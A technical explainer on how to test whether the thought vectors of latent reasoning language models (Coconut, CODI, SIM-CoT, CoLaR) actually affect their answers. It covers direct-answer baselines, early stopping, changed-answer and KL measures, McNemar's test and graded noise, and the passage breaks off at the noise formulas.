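# Testing whether latent reasoning vectors matter: noise, replacement and swapping, and what it means when accuracy survives

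## What thought vectors are and what the tests ask of them

A language model usually handles a multi-step problem by writing out the steps before the answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Latent reasoning models skip the writing. At each step, the model feeds its hidden state, the last vector of numbers it computed, back to itself as the next input, instead of picking a word and reading that back in. Papers call these vectors continuous thoughts, latent thoughts or latent tokens; a plainer name is thought vectors.

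Thought vectors are attractive because they are faster than written steps. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a latent reasoning system called Coconut and timed a small model (GPT-2) at 0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem with thought vectors, against 0.26 seconds with written steps. But nobody can read the reasoning in the vectors, or tell by looking whether they contain any. The model might run through its latent steps and reach the answer another way. Researchers therefore damage or exchange the vectors and see whether the answers change.

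### The latent loop

An ordinary text model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding and passes the whole sequence through its layers. The last layer produces a hidden state $h$ at the final position. Multiplying $h$ by an output matrix $W$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token, whose embedding becomes the next input.

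Latent reasoning leaves out the scoring and the picking:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a special token that marks the start of latent reasoning.
2. The hidden state at the start marker becomes the first thought vector, $z_1$, and takes the next place in the sequence as if it were a token's embedding.
3. The model reads $z_1$, and the hidden state at that position becomes $z_2$. Each further pass is a latent step of the same kind, until there are $T$ thought vectors.
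4. The software inserts an end marker, and the model goes back to picking tokens and writes the answer.

In symbols, with question tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and embedding function $e$:

$$U_0=[e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n),e(\text{start})]$$

$$z_t=g\big(F(U_{t-1})\big),\qquad U_t=U_{t-1}\oplus z_t,\qquad t=1,\dots,T$$

$F$ runs the model on a sequence and returns the last-layer hidden state at the final position, and $\oplus$ appends a vector to the sequence. The map $g$ is applied between passes. It is the identity in Coconut and a small two-layer network in CODI, a later system.

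$T$ is usually a constant, often six. Hao and colleagues also tried using a classifier to determine when to stop. It worked about as well as a fixed length, so they kept the fixed length for simplicity.

### The benchmark problems

Most of the tests use two kinds of problem. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, is a set of grade-school math word problems. In one, John cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4 inches. The grass grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the problem asks how much he pays in a year. The steps are 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3, and 100 × 3 = 300.

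Deng and colleagues made the GSM8K-Aug training set by using GPT-4 to expand the original GSM8K training problems to about 385,000 and reducing the reasoning to equations. In one problem, a company has 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. The reasoning is 600 × 30 / 100 = 180, 600 × 10 / 100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240, 600 − 240 = 360. Models are trained on these equations and then tested on the 1,319 test problems of the original GSM8K.

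ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for the Coconut paper, is a set of logic puzzles with invented words. Each problem lists a few dozen statements such as "Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", mixed with irrelevant ones, and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The program that generates the puzzles ensures that a chain of statements connects Tom to only one of the two options. The shortest such chain averages 3.8 links.

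A ProsQA answer is one of two words given in the question, so a blind guess is right half the time. The answer to an arithmetic problem is usually a number that appears nowhere in the text, and a wrong number can be a clue to what went wrong.

### How the models learn to do it

The four methods that recur in the tests all start from written reasoning steps, but they differ in how those steps affect the vectors.

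In **Coconut**, Hao and colleagues first train the model on complete written reasoning, then replace the written steps with thought vectors in stages. Stage $k$ replaces the first $k$ steps, using two vectors per step in arithmetic and one per step in ProsQA, and the stages continue until no written steps remain. The training loss covers only the text after the vectors, so it shapes a vector only through the vector's effect on predicting that text. The loss does not require a vector to summarise the step it replaced.

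**CODI** (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps and then the answer, while the student produces six thought vectors and then the answer. A distillation loss pulls the student's hidden state at the colon in "The answer is:" towards the teacher's at every layer. CODI deletes the last written step from the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy its answer from that step. Leaving it in lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%.

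**SIM-CoT** (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Coconut or CODI. During training, it adds a second network, a decoder, that must write out the $k$-th reasoning step from the $k$-th thought vector alone, and it backpropagates the decoder's errors through that vector. It discards the decoder after training, so the finished model runs exactly as it would under Coconut or CODI.

**CoLaR**, introduced in *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), trains the vectors to match compressed text. It adds up the embeddings of $c$ consecutive reasoning tokens and divides the sum by $\sqrt{c}$, because a plain average would shrink their spread. It trains an extra output, the latent head, to predict the next compressed embedding. The head gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the next thought vector is a random draw from that distribution. Reinforcement learning then rewards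 the draws that led to correct answers.

CoLaR therefore differs from the loop above in two ways that affect testing. It feeds back a sample that the head derives from the hidden state, whereas Coconut feeds back the hidden state itself. Two undisturbed CoLaR runs on the same question can also differ, so a changed answer is weak evidence that a disturbance had an effect unless the tester fixes the random seed.

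Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, sort the four methods by how closely training constrains the vectors. Coconut and CODI constrain them weakly, while SIM-CoT and CoLaR constrain them strongly. This division is useful for describing what the vectors contain, but none of the four losses requires the answer to depend on them. A model can satisfy the answer part of the loss just as well by getting the answer directly from the question.

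### Two routes from question to answer

How could a model get the answer straight from the question, with six thought vectors in between? Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, write latent reasoning as a causal model with two equations. Without the noise terms and in slightly altered notation:

$$z_t=f_t(z_1,\dots,z_{t-1},x),\qquad y=r(z_1,\dots,z_T,x)$$

In the latent route, the question $x$ determines the thought vectors, which help determine the answer $y$. The question also appears by itself in the second equation, which gives it a direct route to the answer. If the model relies on the direct route alone, the latent steps don't affect the answer and the model has a shortcut.

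The direct route exists because of attention, which lets one position in the sequence take in information from others. At every layer, each position computes a query, a key and a value. It compares its query with the keys of all positions up to and including its own, turns the matches into weights, and takes in the weighted sum of the values. An answer token can put its weight on the thought positions, on the question, or on both. Cui and colleagues give two examples from Coconut. In a ProsQA problem, the ten positions with the most weight for each piece of the answer were all in the question (leaving out the single top position, which collects attention regardless of content). In a GSM8K problem, most of the ten were thought positions. These examples illustrate the two routes, but they don't establish a general pattern, and attention weights show only which positions a token attended to.

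A position cannot attend to anything after it, so its keys and values never change once the model has processed it. The software stores them in the attention cache, or KV cache, for later tokens to use. After the latent loop, the sample code for CODI gives the model only the end marker, the answer and the cache of everything earlier. That cache contains the keys and values of both the question and the thought positions.

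Anyone who interferes with a thought vector has to keep the cache in mind. Suppose a tester wants to overwrite $z_3$.

- Timing matters. If the model has already processed the position and the tester leaves the cache alone, later tokens go on reading keys and values that came from the original $z_3$, and the test has changed nothing.
- The change spreads. The model computes $z_4$ from a sequence that now contains the false $z_3$, then $z_5$ from both. Li and colleagues define their intervention this way, with every later step recomputed. To isolate the effect of $z_3$ alone, a tester would have to hold the later vectors at their original values.
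- The position stays in use. Even with zeros at the input, the layers above it can still attend to the question from that position, and its stored keys and values will carry what they found. Overwriting removes a vector and leaves a place where the model can compute.

The last point means that the question can affect the answer by a third path, which runs through the thought *positions* but doesn't use the content of the thought *vectors* that the tester replaced.

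### What "load-bearing" claims

Calling a thought vector load-bearing is a causal claim that, with the same question and model, different content in that vector would have produced a different answer. Testing this claim requires comparing a run with the original vector to a run with the vector changed. The effect can also be partial. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) object to sorting vectors into used and unused. They found cases where removing the thought vectors left accuracy intact, but amplifying certain directions within them still flipped answers.

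Under the one word there are three separate claims, and a test that supports one of them may say nothing about the others.

*Necessity* means that the answer fails without the vector. Li and colleagues test it by setting one thought vector to zero and counting how many final answers change. If an answer doesn't change, the model may still have used the vector in the undisturbed run. Aswal and colleagues point out that language models often contain several circuits for the same behaviour, so another circuit may take over once the vector is gone.

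*Sufficiency* means that the vector alone can carry the result. Here the tester goes the other way and puts the thoughts into a run where everything else points to a different answer. Aswal and colleagues run the model on one problem, run it again on a partner problem with a different answer, and then copy internal activations from the first run into the second. They score the copy by how far it restores the original output:

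$$\mathrm{IE}=1-\frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{partner}}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far a run's output probabilities are from the original run's. A score of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative score means that the copy moved the output further from the original. On arithmetic, copying all the thought positions together restored more of the original output in Coconut and CODI than copying the question positions did. On ProsQA, copying the thought positions restored almost nothing. The arithmetic result is good evidence that the thought positions can carry an arithmetic result. It falls slightly short of being evidence about the vectors themselves, because the copied activations come from inside the layers and include information those positions had already received from the original question.

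(Li and colleagues use "sufficiency" for something else, namely how many latent steps the model needs before the correct answer comes out.)

*Content* is the most demanding claim. It means that a different vector gives a *predictably* different answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) frames its interventions around whether manipulating the vectors controls the output predictably. Suppose one thought vector in the 600-employee problem carries the 180 promotions, and we replace it with the vector from an otherwise identical problem in which 25% got a promotion, so that it carries 150. If the model calculates with the value in the vector, the answer should change from 360 to 390. If the answer is 17 instead, the intervention has broken something without showing what the vector meant.

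Latent vectors can be necessary for a model's answers without carrying information specific to the problem. *CALR* (2026) reports this in a different family of models, visual "optical-character" latent reasoners. In the continuous version, the answers depended on the latents, yet the latents were interchangeable between problems. *CALR* calls this a "load-bearing interface without problem-specific reasoning". The model needed something of the right kind in those positions, but the particulars of the problem came from elsewhere. A necessity test alone cannot show whether Coconut or CODI behaves similarly.

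### Why a decoded number does not settle it

One can also try to read a thought vector without intervening on it. The vector comes from a last-layer hidden state, so one can multiply that hidden state by $W$, as if the model were about to write a token, and see which tokens score highest. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) show a problem in which Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens at successive positions include 30, then 40, then 70, the numbers a person would write down when solving it. Across the models they tested, they could find a complete, correct chain of steps in 65% to 93% of the problems that a model answered correctly.

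This shows that the number is present, but not that the answer depends on it. Shen and colleagues give an example in which Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, 6 times as many on Tuesday and 41 in total by Wednesday, and the question asks for Wednesday's distance. The hidden state at the start marker already decodes to 24, which is 4 × 6. No thought vector existed at that point, so the model had computed the product in a single pass over the question. A later position may also be able to compute 24 from the question, without using the copy in the thought vector.

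Aswal and colleagues tested the inference with a control. They trained a model on Coconut's stage-by-stage schedule but filled the thought positions with learned placeholder tokens, the same for every problem, so that no hidden state was fed back in. Its hidden states at those positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. Plain GPT-2 without the training scored near zero, so the decoding reflected something real, but it wasn't specific to the feedback loop. Being able to read 24 in a vector therefore doesn't establish that the model used that 24 to reach its answer. CODI may still use its thought vectors, and the intervention results on arithmetic suggest that it does.

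With SIM-CoT, readability is even weaker evidence that the model uses the vectors, because the decoder loss trains each vector to be readable. Readable vectors show that this training worked, but the answer tokens can still attend directly to the question instead of relying on the vectors.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also alter the numbers in the question and check whether the decoded values change as the proposed step predicts. They restrict the analysis to GSM8K-Aug after finding that the logic puzzles hardly need latent steps. The check rules out some coincidences, but altering the question changes both the thought vectors and everything the answer tokens can read directly. Separating the two effects requires keeping the question fixed and changing only the vector.

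## Baselines and measures to fix before the test

A tester who changes only the vectors gets two accuracy scores, one before the change and one after. To interpret them, the tester also needs to know how well the model does without latent reasoning. Suppose a model gets 56% of arithmetic problems right, and 30% after the tester ruins its thought vectors. If it also gets 30% when it answers at once, with no latent steps, then the vectors were adding 26 points and the change removed the whole gain, even though more than half of the accuracy survived. If it gets 56% when it answers at once, the vectors were adding nothing, and the drop to 30% means that the change broke something else.

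The direct-answer floor is a model's accuracy without latent steps. CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, gets about 56% on GSM8K, and strong noise in Cui and colleagues' test reduced that to 27%. A tester should decide how to measure the floor before disrupting anything, because different methods can give results more than 20 points apart, and choosing one afterwards can let the tester choose the conclusion.

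### Three ways to measure the floor

The easiest way to get a baseline without latent steps is to set $T=0$ in the model under test. The software puts the end marker directly after the start marker, and the model then answers. The scores with and without latent steps come from the same weights, so the difference between them measures what the steps add when the model runs, separate from what it learned in training.

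A model trained with six thought vectors may never have had to answer without them. The input is then off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model met in training, and the floor may come out too low. Coconut's training starts from written steps, so a Coconut model with no latent steps to run may go back to writing them. In Cui and colleagues' tests, ordinary Coconut often skipped to the answer when it had fewer vectors than usual, but a variant that kept seeing early-stage examples throughout training wrote out the missing steps as text. At $T=0$ that variant would probably score the same as written reasoning, so its score could not be used as a floor. To prevent this, the tester has to insert the marker that opens the answer as well as the one that ends the latent steps.

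A second way is to train another model from the same base on questions and answers alone. Hao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both did this, and *Sep-Latent* (2026), a recent method built around separator tokens, still includes such a model among its baselines. This model is trained only to answer immediately, so the test format matches its training. Comparing it with the latent model helps show whether the latent method as a whole is worth using. The comparison is a poor guide to what the vectors do, because the latent model also learned from worked solutions that the other model never saw, and sometimes trained for longer. On the logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their direct-answer GPT-2 models for 25 passes over the data, their CODI models for 40 and their Coconut models for 50.

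The third way removes that difference by training one model to answer in all modes. A control token in the prompt determines whether it answers at once, writes out its steps or runs latent steps. For Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe add up the losses of the three modes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}$$

with all three weights equal to 1. For CODI they add its distillation loss. The direct mode now has the same weights and the same training data as the latent mode, and it has practised its own format. The cost is that somebody has to train a new model, and the new model is not the one under test. Its floor can't simply be subtracted from the original model's score.

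All three floors come from models that answer at once, without thought positions. A model with ruined vectors still has these positions and can use them to gather information from the question, so it could beat the floor even if its vectors contributed nothing. The placeholder model that Aswal and colleagues trained, pause-as-thought, is the natural extra baseline because it has the positions without the feedback. If Coconut scores higher than this model, the extra positions alone can't explain the difference.

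### Separately trained models

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained direct-answer, written-reasoning, Coconut and CODI models on three datasets (for CODI with GPT-2 on arithmetic they used the checkpoint that its developers had released). Besides GSM8K-Aug and ProsQA they included PrOntoQA, an older set of logic puzzles with true-or-false answers. A typical one gives a list of statements such as "Max is a vumpus" and "Each vumpus is a brimpus" and asks whether Max is not wooden. The test sets have 1,319, 500 and 800 problems respectively. These are the accuracies in per cent:

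| Base model | Method | GSM8K-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | Direct answer | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-2 | Written steps | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Direct answer | 30.1 | 99.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written steps | 59.4 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 35.7 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
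| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 56.0 | 93.6 | 99.0 |

On arithmetic, CODI scores about 25 points higher than direct answering with either base model, GPT-2 or Llama. Coconut scores 16 points higher than direct answering with GPT-2 but under 6 points higher with Llama, so disrupting its latent vectors on Llama can remove only a small advantage. On PrOntoQA with Llama, direct answering beats both latent methods, so there is no advantage to remove.

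Direct-answer scores on PrOntoQA are high because, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed, a counting rule solves every puzzle in it. At each step, the rule moves to the next category that has the most categories or properties under it. In the puzzle about Max, who is both a vumpus and a lorpus, the text gives two categories or properties for vumpuses and only one for lorpuses, so the rule correctly picks vumpus. A model could learn to do this by tracking which words appear most often, without following any chain of logic.

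On ProsQA with GPT-2, Coconut gets 98.0% and the direct-answer model gets 76.0%. The two models also differ in training, so this comparison can't establish that the thought vectors cause the 22-point gap, or that they let the model explore several chains of statements at once, as Hao and colleagues suggested. The obvious check is to remove the vectors from the same Coconut model.

### Stopping the latent steps early

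Dilgren and Wiegreffe do this by inserting the end marker after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the usual six vectors. They compare each answer with the one the model gives after all six. Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate the method with a man called Baldur, who draws 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon. Each pail holds 5 litres, so he gets 55 litres a day. The model's answers were:

| Thought vectors allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
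|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer | 85 | 85 | 55 | 165 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The *first match* is the smallest number of vectors at which the answer agrees with the final one, here 2. The *stable match* is the smallest number from which it agrees and stays the same, here 4. If $\hat y(\ell)$ is the answer after $\ell$ vectors,

$$\text{first}=\min\{\ell:\hat y(\ell)=\hat y(6)\},\qquad \text{stable}=\min\{\ell:\hat y(k)=\hat y(6)\text{ for all }k\ge\ell\}.$$

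The stable match is the safer of the two measures, especially on a puzzle with two options, where an early answer can agree with the final one by luck. Both measures compare the model's answers with its own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer at every length has a stable match of zero.

The table below gives the average stable match as a percentage of the full reasoning. For the written-reasoning models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed whole written steps instead of vectors. On arithmetic, they used the 1,194 test problems whose listed steps lead to the listed answer.

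| Base model | Method | GSM8K-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | Written steps | 99.3 | 47.1 | 97.7 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 69.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 53.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written steps | 90.6 | 54.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Coconut with GPT-2 gave the same ProsQA answers with no vectors as with six, to the precision of the table. Its baseline accuracy without vectors is therefore about 98% when measured in the same model, whereas training a separate model gives a baseline of 76%. Anyone using the 76% baseline would wrongly attribute to the vectors 22 percentage points of accuracy that the model keeps without them.

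On arithmetic, the models need some of their vectors but not all. CODI's answer stopped changing after an average of 3.2 of six vectors on GPT-2 and 2.3 on Llama. Problems varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points, so some need no vectors and others need nearly all of them. Coconut's answer on Llama stopped changing earliest, which is consistent with its small lead over direct answering.

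Cui and colleagues also varied the number of latent steps, but measured accuracy instead of agreement. With no latent steps, CODI on Llama still got around 30% on GSM8K, close to the separately trained model's 30.1%. The two floors therefore happen to be about the same for this model on arithmetic. On ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed with the number of steps for Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT.

CoLaR was the exception. Without latent steps, its accuracy fell almost to zero on GSM8K and to about 50% on ProsQA, the level expected from guessing. Cui and colleagues conclude that CoLaR relies heavily on its vectors, which they attribute to the closer supervision the vectors get in training. That may be right, but the same base models reach 16.8% or 30.1% when trained to answer immediately, far above CoLaR's near-zero score. Either CoLaR never learned to answer without its vectors or the unfamiliar format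 broke it, and the score doesn't show which. Relying on the vectors also doesn't mean CoLaR benefits from them, because its ordinary accuracy on GSM8K with Llama was 25%, which a model without latent vectors can beat.

Li and colleagues also stop the latent steps early, but they count a problem as solved at step $k$ if the model gives the right answer at any stopping point up to $k$. Baldur's problem would count as solved at step 3, where the answer is 165. Each further step gives the model another attempt, and the curve can't go down. Several of their GSM8K curves rise all the way to the sixth step, and some of the rise may come from the extra attempts. Their curves also start at one latent step, so they contain no floor. To get one, the tester needs to measure plain accuracy at each stopping point, including zero latent steps.

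### One model, three modes

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give two possible explanations for an answer that stays the same without vectors. The task may be too easy to need latent steps, or the gains that earlier papers credited to latent steps may come from the training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the three-mode models to isolate the effect of training. The table below shows latent reasoning's lead over direct answering in percentage points, first between separately trained models and then within one three-mode model. Negative values mean latent reasoning did worse.

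| Method | GSM8K-Aug: separate / one model | PrOntoQA: separate / one model | ProsQA: separate / one model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 16.3 / −0.3 | 11.1 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 5.6 / 0.9 | −1.0 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 25.4 / 5.9 | 7.2 / 0.3 | 5.6 / 0.2 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 25.9 / −2.4 | −6.2 / 0.0 | 11.2 / −0.4 |

The advantage of latent reasoning almost disappears on the logic puzzles. The largest remaining difference on ProsQA is 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. Together with the early-stopping results, this strongly suggests that the gain on these puzzles came from the training rather than the thought vectors.

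The arithmetic figures shrink almost as much, and they are harder to interpret. If direct answering is nearly as good as latent reasoning on GSM8K too, it is unclear why cutting CODI's latent steps short changes its answers. One partial explanation may be that three-mode training weakens the latent mode. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 19.9 points in the three-mode CODI model on Llama, but by only 3.4 points when the two were trained as separate models. The latent mode must have got worse unless three-mode training improved written reasoning by more than 16 points, which seems unlikely. Checkpoint selection may have contributed, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the checkpoint with the best harmonic mean over the three modes, which is not necessarily the one with the best latent mode.

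The figures also vary from one training run to another. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compare their model with an earlier three-mode CODI model on the same base. The latent mode scored 4.9 points above direct answering in the earlier model and 2.4 points below it in theirs. Both results are far below the 24.7-point gain that Shen and colleagues reported between separate models. The three-mode control is therefore good evidence that comparing separately trained models exaggerates the value of latent steps, but it doesn't establish that the vectors in an ordinary CODI model contribute nothing on arithmetic. For a disruption test on a finished model, the most relevant floor is that model's own $T=0$ score, with a separately trained model as a check that the format hasn't broken the finished one.

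### What to measure

After setting a floor, the tester needs to decide what counts as an effect. Four measures cover most purposes, and a test should report more than one.

*Accuracy* is the share of problems that the model gets right. Most papers report it, but it stays the same when the model switches from one wrong answer to another, or when gains on some problems cancel losses on others.

The *changed-answer rate* is the share of problems whose answer differs after the disruption, whether or not either answer is right. Li and colleagues call it the flip rate. If $\hat y_i$ is the model's undisturbed answer to problem $i$ and $\tilde y_i$ its answer after the disruption,

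$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tilde y_i\neq \hat y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. Randomness has to stay out of this number. Li and colleagues use deterministic runs where they can and fixed random seeds otherwise. Where neither is possible, as with a sampling model behind an interface that hides the seed, the tester can run the undisturbed model twice and use the changed-answer rate between those two runs as the zero point.

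*Probability shift* picks up effects that are too small to change the answer. Comparing probabilities is awkward when the two runs write different text, so the tester uses teacher forcing: the software feeds the model the correct answer token by token, whatever the model itself would have written, and records its probabilities for the next token each time. The clean and disrupted runs then face the same text. Li and colleagues compare the two sets of probabilities with the KL divergence and average over the $m$ tokens of the correct answer:

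$$K=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{u=1}^{m}\sum_{v}p_u(v)\log\frac{p_u(v)}{q_u(v)}$$

Here $p_u(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ in place $u$ in the clean run, and $q_u(v)$ is its probability there in the disrupted run. They read out these probabilities at intermediate steps to trace how a change at one step spreads to later ones. The same formula, applied at the end of the latent loop, gives the effect on the answer.

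Suppose an answer is one token with only two candidates, and the correct one has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run and 0.6 in the disrupted run. The model still answers correctly, so neither accuracy nor the changed-answer rate reflects the shift, but the KL divergence is $K=0.9\log(0.9/0.6)+0.1\log(0.1/0.4)\approx0.23$ with natural logarithms. If the disruption had raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, $K$ would be about 0.31. The KL divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A tester who wants to know whether the correct answer became less likely should also record its log-probability in each run.

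*Floor-corrected loss* is this reference's own calculation, and it puts the floor into the result:

$$L=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{disrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The $A$s are accuracies. A value of 0 means that the disruption didn't lower accuracy, and 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of direct answering. For CODI on Llama, clean accuracy is 56.0% and the floor is 30.1%, so a disruption that left 43.0% would lower accuracy by 13 points. That is less than a quarter of the clean accuracy but about half of the 25.9 points that the latent steps could have contributed, so $L\approx0.5$. A value above 1 means that the model does worse with disrupted vectors than with none. The disruption has then probably done some damage beyond removing information, for example by feeding the model inputs that it can't handle.

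The formula fails when the clean score and the floor are close. On ProsQA, Coconut's clean score is about equal to its $T=0$ floor, so the denominator is near zero and any stray error would produce an enormous loss or gain. No correction can help, because the latent vectors give Coconut no advantage on ProsQA that a test could remove. When the floor is above the clean score, as with the 30.1% floor for CoLaR on Llama, the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless.

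### Telling a change from chance

Accuracy on a finite test set is uncertain. With 1,319 problems, a score of 37% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.37\times0.63}{1319}}\approx0.013,$$

or about 1.3 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 34.4% to 39.6%. A tester might conclude that nothing less than a few points can count as a change. But the clean and disrupted runs face the same problems, and comparing them problem by problem gives more information than comparing two totals.

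Take an invented test on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. The model gets 488 right before the disruption and 478 after it.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right before | 368 | 120 |
| Wrong before | 110 | 721 |

Accuracy falls by 0.8 points, from 37.0% to 36.2%, but 120 problems go from right to wrong and 110 from wrong to right, so at least 230 answers (17%) change. Reporting only the accuracy loss would suggest that the vectors hardly matter. The true rate of changed answers is probably higher than 17%, since some of the 721 problems that are wrong both times may get a different wrong answer. If 200 do, the rate is 33%. Published swapping tests include real cases where accuracy stays stable while many answers change.

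To test whether the loss of accuracy is real, one can ignore the problems that were right both times or wrong both times and look only at the 230 that switched. If the disruption had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The difference between the two groups would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{230}$. This is McNemar's test, and here it gives

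$$z=\frac{120-110}{\sqrt{120+110}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{230}}\approx0.66.$$

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time, so the test provides no evidence that accuracy fell. With 230 switches, the two groups would have to differ by at least 30 problems, or 2.3 points of accuracy, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

The same 0.8-point loss can be convincing if few problems switch. If 11 went from right to wrong and only 1 from wrong to right, the difference would still be 10, but coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The tester therefore has to keep the answer to every problem from both runs, because the two accuracy scores don't show how many problems switched in each direction.

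McNemar's test checks only for a net change in accuracy, so a $z$ of 0.66 isn't evidence that the vectors are unused. In a deterministic model, an undisturbed second run would change no answers, so 230 switches show that the disruption affected the answers. They don't show that it did so by removing useful information, because a model can also change its answers when it gets an input it can't handle.

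The floor has its own sampling error, which matters most when the latent advantage is small. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's table, Coconut on Llama leads direct answering by 5.6 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 9 points for that lead. A disruption that lowered accuracy by 5 points could then equal anywhere from about half the latent advantage to more than twice that advantage.

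These calculations don't account for differences in training. Shen and colleagues reported 45.3% for Coconut on Llama, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe obtained 35.7%, probably because the two groups chose different training settings. If the floor is about 30%, a 5-point loss would be a third of the latent advantage in the first model and nine-tenths in the second. A tester who takes the clean score from one paper and the floor from another can get a floor-corrected loss that is far too high or too low, so both should come from the same base model, data and test problems, and ideally from the same trained model.

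## Adding noise in graded amounts

The mildest way to test a thought vector is to add a little random noise to it. The tester then increases the noise until almost nothing of the original vector is left, and plots accuracy at each level. A single overwrite gives only the last point of that curve. The earlier points indicate how precise a vector has to be for the model to use it, and whether accuracy falls gradually or holds steady and then drops.

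The shape of the curve depends on how the tester adds the noise. Two tests with the same numerical noise level can disturb the vectors by very different amounts.

### Setting up the test

The tester has to settle five things first.

1. Which steps to disturb. Noise in one vector tests that vector, while noise in all six tests the latent route as a whole.
2. Where the noise enters. The small network that CODI applies between latent steps can stretch or shrink noise that enters before it, so it is safer to add the noise to the vector that the model actually reads.
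3. The formula and the levels. One level should be zero, run through the same code, to check that the code itself changes nothing.
4. Whether the model recomputes later steps, which lets the noise spread. To prevent this, the tester can record all six clean vectors, add noise to the copies and feed those in, so that each vector carries only its own noise.
5. How many random seeds to use. Each seed gives a different draw of noise, which may happen to spoil a problem or spare it.

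Overall accuracy can be estimated with few random draws of noise per problem. If the noise left every answer with a 50% chance of being correct, one draw per problem on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1319}$, or 1.4 percentage points, and five draws would reduce it to 0.6. Claims about single problems need many more draws, because after one wrong answer, the noise might make the model fail that problem every time or only half the time.

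The choice of steps matters a good deal. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) includes a noise scan on a GPT-2 latent reasoning model, with 16 runs on each of 300 problems and three seeds. These are the accuracies in per cent when the noise starts at step 0 and at step 3:

| σ | Start at step 0 | Start at step 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| 0.5 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
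| 1 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| 1.5 | 30.0 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 32.1 |

At the highest noise level, accuracy is 14 points higher with the later start. Starting later leaves the early vectors clean but also disturbs fewer vectors in total, so the scan can't show which of the two made the difference. Separating them would take runs that disturb one step at a time.

Besides accuracy and changed answers, the tester should count outputs that are no longer answers, because gibberish provides little evidence about what the vector contained. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, counts an output as broken if it has at most one character, if more than half of its five-word sequences are repeats, or if fewer than 30% of its characters are letters or digits. The first rule would wrongly reject a correct answer of 7, so an arithmetic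 test needs a different rule, such as checking whether the output contains a number.

### Three noise formulas

Let $\epsilon$ be a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a thought vector. The length of a vector, written $\lVert z\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The three common formulas are:

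$$\text{additive:}\quad \tilde z=z+\sigma\epsilon$$

$$\text{mixing:}\quad \tilde z=(1-r)z+r\epsilon$$

$$\text{length-scaled:}\quad \tilde z=z+\alpha\lVert z\rVert\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}$$

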